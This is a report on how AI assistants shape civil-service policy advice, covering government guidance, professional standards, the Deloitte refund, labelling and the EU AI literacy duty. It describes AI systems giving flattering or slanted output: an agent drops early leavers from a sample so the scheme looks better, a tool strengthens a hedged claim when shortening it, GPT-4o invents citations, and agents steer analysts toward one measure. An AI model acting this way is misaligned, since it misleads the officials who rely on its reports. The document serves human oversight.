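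On the second morning, she notices that the agent's sample is smaller than the enrolment list. The agent has dropped people who left in the first week. She puts them back, because the department paid for their places and leaving them out would make the scheme look better than it is. The agent then runs all eight specifications. Participants earn £150 a month more than similar jobseekers, but only £90 more than applicants who didn't get a place. The table shows the total gain per place, with and without a 20% deduction for displacement.

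| Comparison group | Displacement | Over 12 months | Over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar jobseekers | Ignored | £1,800 | £3,600 |
| Similar jobseekers | 20% deducted | £1,440 | £2,880 |
| Applicants who missed out | Ignored | £1,080 | £2,160 |
| Applicants who missed out | 20% deducted | £864 | £1,728 |

The gains don't cover the £2,000 cost within 12 months under any of the four specifications, but they do within 24 months under three of them if the gains last. The analyst writes the recommendation herself and includes the table in the briefing. She advises extending the scheme for one year, by which time the department will have data on second-year earnings. When the AI tool shortens her text, she compares the two versions and changes "covers its cost" back to "could cover its cost".

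She fills in the log as she makes each decision. Its main entries are:

| Choice | Before using AI | AI's contribution | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Extend, shrink or end | Added payments to employers | Included, because the minister could fund them instead |
| Comparison group | Applicants who missed out | Favoured similar jobseekers | Reported both, because her colleague also disagreed with her |
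| Period | 12 months | Favoured 24 months | Reported both, because the second year is an assumption |
| Early leavers | Not considered | Dropped them | Restored them, because their places cost money |
| Recommendation | Extend for three years | None requested | Extend for one year, because the result depends on the second year |

A reviewer starts with the analyst's first note, so that he sees the question before the AI's framing of it. He checks the timestamps to confirm that she approved the eight specifications before any results existed. He searches the code for exclusions that aren't in the log, and he repeats the evidence request on another model to see whether new options appear. He also asks the analyst to argue for counting only 12 months instead of 24. If she can't, she has probably adopted the case for 24 months without weighing it.

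The note, the colleague's choices, the log and the review take about three hours of staff time. These steps could still miss a relevant study that neither model finds and neither colleague knows about.

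## Guidance for officials and professional analysts

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. Officials' obligations depend on government guidance, professional standards and, in the EU, their employer's duty to help staff understand AI. These rules deal mainly with false statements, discrimination and leaked data.

A hypothetical analyst like those in the farm trial can test whether the guidance also covers influence. She gets every figure right, but she measures the programme by yield per hectare because her AI agent argued for it, and she never considers yield per dollar.

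### What governments require

The main British document is the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025). The fourth of its ten principles is "meaningful human control at the right stages". Individual users are responsible for a system's outputs and their consequences, so they must check that the outputs are accurate, lawful, non-discriminatory and harmless. When the stakes are high, the department must also have someone validate the outputs. A shorter government version, archived in July 2026, requires humans to validate "all high-risk decisions influenced by AI".

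The farm analyst would pass these checks because her figures are accurate and her report does not discriminate against anyone. If her department treated the recommendation as high-risk, a second person would check her estimate and find it correct.

The playbook mentions that a prompt's wording can accidentally introduce bias. But its remedies mostly concern unfairness between groups of people, such as comparing a system's performance for each group, which wouldn't reveal a preference for one measure of yield. It also warns that users may create new bias by ignoring an AI system's recommendations or attending to only some of them, but the analysts in the farm trial had nearly the opposite problem.

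Germany's equivalent guidelines are the *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, which the interior ministry issued in 2025 and the digital ministry (BMDS) now hosts. Under them, officials can't hand responsibility for a decision to an AI system, and they should check its output against their own subject knowledge before using it. The amount of oversight needed depends on the case, and sometimes a person must be able to trace and assess every result and the factors behind it. At a minimum, someone must be able to switch the system off at any time, but this doesn't help an analyst who sees no reason to do so.

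Two passages in the German guidelines come closer to the problem of influence. One says that staff must learn the limits of AI systems so that they keep checking the output, citing automation bias as the reason. The other, a footnote, says that using several AI systems in parallel can help identify the distortions of any one of them. If the analyst had tried a second system and its output had favoured yield per dollar, she would have discovered that she had a choice. The footnote permits this check but doesn't require it.

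The Swiss duty is the hardest for a careless user to meet. As Marsh reports, the federal government's AI competence network says that officials "must be able to justify at all times any decisions" based on the results of generative AI. An official who can't explain why she chose yield per hectare breaks this rule. But the farm analysts could mostly have explained their choices, because they had learned the agent's arguments and often repeated them. The duty would be more effective if officials also had to explain why they rejected the main alternative. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan zur KI-Strategie der Bundesverwaltung* sets out plans to strengthen and expand the network, which could then add this requirement.

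*Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service* (Bennett Institute for Public Policy, 2025) is written mainly for people who do policy and analytical work in Britain. The institute (2025) describes it as an 80-page guide by Aleksei Turobov for senior officials and policy teams. The guide isn't binding, and it complements an official framework that the playbook had replaced a month earlier.

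The Bennett guide and the German guidelines both recommend trying several prompts for the same task, and Marsh supports this advice. A fact sheet from the Swiss Federal Administration makes a similar recommendation. Of all the official advice, this is the most likely to expose an answer that depends on how the user phrased the question. It works less well against a stable preference, such as the one the farm trial's agent showed when it had no assigned side, because rewording the request might well produce more support for the same options.

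### Different rules in different ministries

The German guidelines let the head of each authority decide which AI systems staff may use, and many authorities have added rules. The government listed these rules in July 2026 in *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (Bundestag, 2026), a reply to MPs from the opposition party Die Linke. At the economics ministry, staff must pass a two-hour online course with five tests before they can use the government's own AI platform. Customs officers may use only prescribed systems. The finance ministry limits public chatbots to public data and has labelling requirements.

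Most of these rules concern data security, training and the choice of system. An official could follow all of them and still rely on a chatbot to select the options a minister sees.

In a separate parliamentary question published by the Bundestag, MPs objected that such fragmentation could lead to different standards of protection within one government. They also feared that authorities might adopt AI to save money before settling who is responsible for mistakes and how people can see the files. Some variation may be justified, because a customs office and a finance ministry face different risks. But a briefing often draws on work from several ministries, and the minister who receives it may not know which rules applied to each part.

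### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues proposed five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The principles are academic advice and have no legal force. The table lists the practice each principle requires and what it could mean for the farm analyst.

| Principle | What an official must do | For the farm analyst |
|---|---|---|
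| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately, and stay able to work without it | Decide beforehand whether the agent may choose the measure |
| Rigour | Check information against original sources and test it with human expertise | Verify the harvest figures and ask a farming specialist about the measure |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | Answer for the choice of yield per hectare |
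| Fairness | Identify who or what the model has under-represented, and look beyond the model | Find out whether some farms care more about money than land |
| Transparency | Say where and how the model was used, in more detail if it affected the substance | Tell the cooperative that the agent proposed the measure |

Applying a generous reading of the principles would catch her mistake. The fairness principle is especially useful because it covers missing ideas and perspectives as well as groups of people, so an official has to look for options the model left out. But no one can answer for a decision until she knows it exists, and an agent settles dozens of details without asking.

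Transparency also depends on officials being able to tell changes in wording from changes in substance. An official who uses a chatbot to shorten a paragraph would need to disclose very little under this principle. But if the chatbot also strengthened a claim, she would disclose that only if she noticed the change.

Fourie and colleagues argue that officials should disclose AI use because people need to understand how a policy came about to accept it as legitimate. In their view, using a model's text without saying so isn't plagiarism, because a model is not an author.

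Their own paper includes an example of such a disclosure. A language model helped to collect and synthesise the source material, criticised parts of the document and wrote the first draft of the table that summarises the principles. Readers can use this to decide which parts to check more closely, but they would also need to see the first draft of the table to find out what the model contributed to it.

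The principles also address loss of skill, stating that officials must remain able to do the work without the model. The German guidelines similarly state that staff should keep the expertise their work requires, but neither document explains how. The Institute for Government suggests either reserving some basic tasks for junior officials or having senior officials teach them directly, much as partners in law firms train new lawyers. Reserving tasks is less efficient but easier to introduce, so the institute would start there and test more ambitious methods alongside it.

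### Standards in the advising professions

Some professions had rules about undue influence long before chatbots existed, and these can reach further than the guidance written for AI.

The international code of ethics for accountants, which also covers auditors, requires them to exercise judgement without undue influence from, or undue reliance on, other people, organisations or technology. It lists automation bias and anchoring among the biases they should watch for. This standard applies even if the result is correct, so it could cover the farm analyst. She would still have to recognise that her reliance on the agent was undue, and the analysts in the trial were poor judges of whether theirs was.

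The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says lawyers may not leave tasks that require their own judgement to a generative AI tool alone. They must also consult the client when the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when a lawyer relies on it to predict the outcome of a lawsuit. They must do so whether or not the output contains an error. A similar rule for officials would require the analyst to tell the minister if an AI agent proposed the measure on which the recommendation depends. The opinion is advisory, and each American state sets its own rules for lawyers.

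American intelligence analysts work under ICD 203, a directive on analytic standards that does not specifically address chatbots but suits the problem well. It requires them to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgement has changed since earlier reports. Under these standards, the farm analyst should have presented yield per dollar as an alternative, regardless of who suggested yield per hectare.

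The *Aqua Book*, a guide for British government analysts, covers quality in analysis generally. Under its guidance, the person who commissions the work should help define the question, and someone other than the analyst should check the result, with more checking when more depends on it. If the analyst had asked the cooperative whether it cared more about land or money, the agent's preference would hardly have mattered.

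Under the American Statistical Association's ethical guidelines, statisticians should oppose efforts to predetermine results and resist pressure to interpret data selectively. These rules protect against a manager who wants a particular answer, because the statistician can usually feel the pressure. A reasonable argument from an AI agent for one method doesn't feel like pressure, so the statistician may not think the rules apply.

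### The Australian refund

The best-known failure of AI-assisted policy advice involved errors of fact. In July 2025 the Australian employment department published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte had written the report under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

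In October 2025 Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Existing rules can deal with this kind of failure. Anyone can look up a reference and find that it is false, and a client can demand a refund for a faulty product. But both Deloitte's checks and the department's missed the errors, which came to light only because the report was public and an outside expert read it closely. Many briefings to ministers never get such scrutiny.

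If GPT-4o had cited only real studies that mostly supported one side, Rudge would have found no fabricated references, and the department would have struggled to claim a refund. Such one-sided citations could still have satisfied every rule about accuracy in the British playbook.

The recommendations may have survived because the argument was sound and the false references added nothing to it, or because the recommendations never depended much on the literature that the report cited for them. The client can't tell which is true from a corrected reference list, but might be able to from a record of how the consultants reached each recommendation.

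### What human oversight involves

After reviewing guidance from Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the EU, Marsh concluded that oversight is too often "a principle to affirm rather than a practice to specify". He found the problem in documents from the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and its data protection supervisor as well as in the national guidelines. He raises six questions about such rules:

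1. What are people accountable for, if an output can be accurate but skewed?
2. What should be visible: the prompts, the outputs, the changes or the reasoning?
3. What must the "human in the loop" do, beyond skimming the text and approving it?
4. Who is a label for, and what should they do once they have read it?
5. How can anyone detect a skew that many users' chatbots share?
6. Does documentation change what people do, or does it only create paperwork?

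The third question exposes a weakness in the British duty to validate outputs. As Marsh points out, the duty assumes that the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed. Someone who reviews the farm analyst's report sees her name, her prose and a defensible method. He has no sign that an agent proposed the method, and so no reason to ask about it.

The fifth is harder because duties on individuals can't solve it. Even if every analyst in a ministry justifies her own work perfectly, no one will notice a shared preference for yield per hectare until someone compares their reports. A manager, an auditor or a central analytical team would have to do that, and the guidance for individual officials doesn't assign this task to anyone.

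Marsh is working on his own guidance, based on three tentative principles: officials should treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make; they must show how they challenged or accepted those choices; and their organisation should have them record and discuss their experience together. The second principle would require the farm analyst to show that she had considered the choice of measure. It isn't yet clear whether Marsh can turn that principle into a procedure that busy people will follow.

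One objection is that detailed procedures would cancel much of the benefit. Marsh accepts that safeguards add work to already difficult and bureaucratic jobs, and that officials value generative AI mainly for its efficiency. He answers that some friction is an essential part of democracy. This is a persuasive defence of checks in general, but it doesn't show that any particular form is worth filling in, a risk he concedes in his sixth question.

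Peer reviewers at ICML often blamed their workload when they broke its AI rules, so a duty to log every prompt would probably fail in a busy ministry. A short question in the template for ministerial advice might work: which choice would most change this recommendation, who or what proposed it, and what happens under the alternative? An official could answer in three sentences, and the minister would learn more from them than from a label saying "AI-assisted". The official could also answer carelessly, so someone senior would occasionally have to ask about the answer.

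### Labels and access to officials' prompts

Outsiders can find out how AI contributed to a policy mainly through official registers, labels and requests for records. British departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, and Germany has a similar public register. The registers describe the tools and their purpose, but Marsh finds that they give only limited information about how a tool might have affected a decision.

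Labelling AI-written text became a political issue in Germany in June 2026, when *Die Zeit* reported that AI had written at least one speech by the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in full. The newspaper thought AI had probably written passages of other speeches, including four to the Bundestag. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which doesn't publish original contributions containing AI-generated text, removed a guest article by Wildberger from its website. *Handelsblatt* took another offline while it checked.

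MPs then asked which speeches AI had written, with which models and prompts, and whether the ministry's files recorded any of this. In its July reply, published by the Bundestag, the government gave no details. It said that text people have checked for substance, style and quality does not normally need a label, and that this matches the AI Act. The Act does exempt text on matters of public interest from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

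There is a reasonable case for this rule, since politicians have always used speechwriters and a label on every speech polished by a chatbot would soon mean nothing. But the rule allows a human check to replace disclosure, and checking for errors does not remove the AI's choices of emphasis. For advice to ministers, the approach of Fourie and colleagues seems better. It would require little disclosure from an official who used a chatbot to tidy the grammar, but much more if the chatbot chose the options, however carefully a person had checked the result.

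Requests to disclose prompts have produced very little. The seven prompts that Peter Kyle wrote as British technology secretary included ones asking for podcasts to appear on and a definition of "digital inclusion". Another asked why AI adoption was so slow among small and medium-sized British businesses. That question assumes adoption is slow, which shows how even a simple prompt can frame a policy problem. The government refused broader requests for disclosure as vexatious, a ground that can cover requests that take disproportionate work to answer.

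AlgorithmWatch made three requests. The one about Wildberger was met with a denial of any official use, and the research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The chancellery's reply about Friedrich Merz was overdue when Marsh published his findings in April 2026. He had found no comparable successful request in Germany or Switzerland.

Judging by the government's July reply, future requests will probably also run into difficulty, because they can't retrieve prompts that nobody filed. The government described prompts as normally being intermediate results of internal work. It said it had no further information about the prompts behind Wildberger's speeches, and that it doesn't record how long the ministry's leaders spend with chatbots.

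Ministers need some privacy to think. If every half-formed question could end up in a newspaper, they would ask fewer or move to private accounts, which would leave even less of a record. A government could protect that privacy and still keep prompts on file for a limited period, so that auditors or a later inquiry could examine the ones behind an important decision. It could also publish its in-house chatbots' system prompts, which reveal nothing about what any minister asked.

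### The EU's AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, the AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI systems to address their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. Under the original wording, organisations had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy as far as they could.

The European Commission proposed dropping this obligation and leaving the task to itself and the member states. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers kept the obligation but weakened it. The new wording is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take "measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation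 explains that strict obligations didn't suit every organisation and were a burden, especially on smaller companies.

That reason applies less well to a finance ministry than to a small business, but both now have the same duty. The duty covers ordinary chatbots as well as specialised systems. It also extends to contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf, so a consultancy that uses AI to write a report for an EU government would be covered. The duty does not apply to British officials.

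*AI literacy*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the law requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. Measures to build AI literacy must take account of what staff already know, how they use AI and whom it affects. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

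Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) proposes three levels of training. An official whose job requires a chatbot would receive the middle level, which covers the system's limits, how to verify its output and when to disclose its use. Only people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would learn to detect bias and override the system. Policy advice isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although bias matters a great deal there too.

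The EU AI Act mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed those rules for systems such as recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2027.

Nobody yet has a good way to tell whether workplace training works. Interface notes that the available tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and it advises against certificates for now because they could become a box-ticking exercise. The experiment with law school admission questions also suggested that general knowledge about AI may not be enough.

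The law leaves the content open, so a ministry could use the duty to teach staff how AI can influence their judgement. It could run a small version of the farm trial in which staff analyse the same data with agents that secretly favour different methods, then compare their recommendations. An official who sees a colleague reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures, with equally good arguments, may find that more convincing than a warning that AI can make mistakes.
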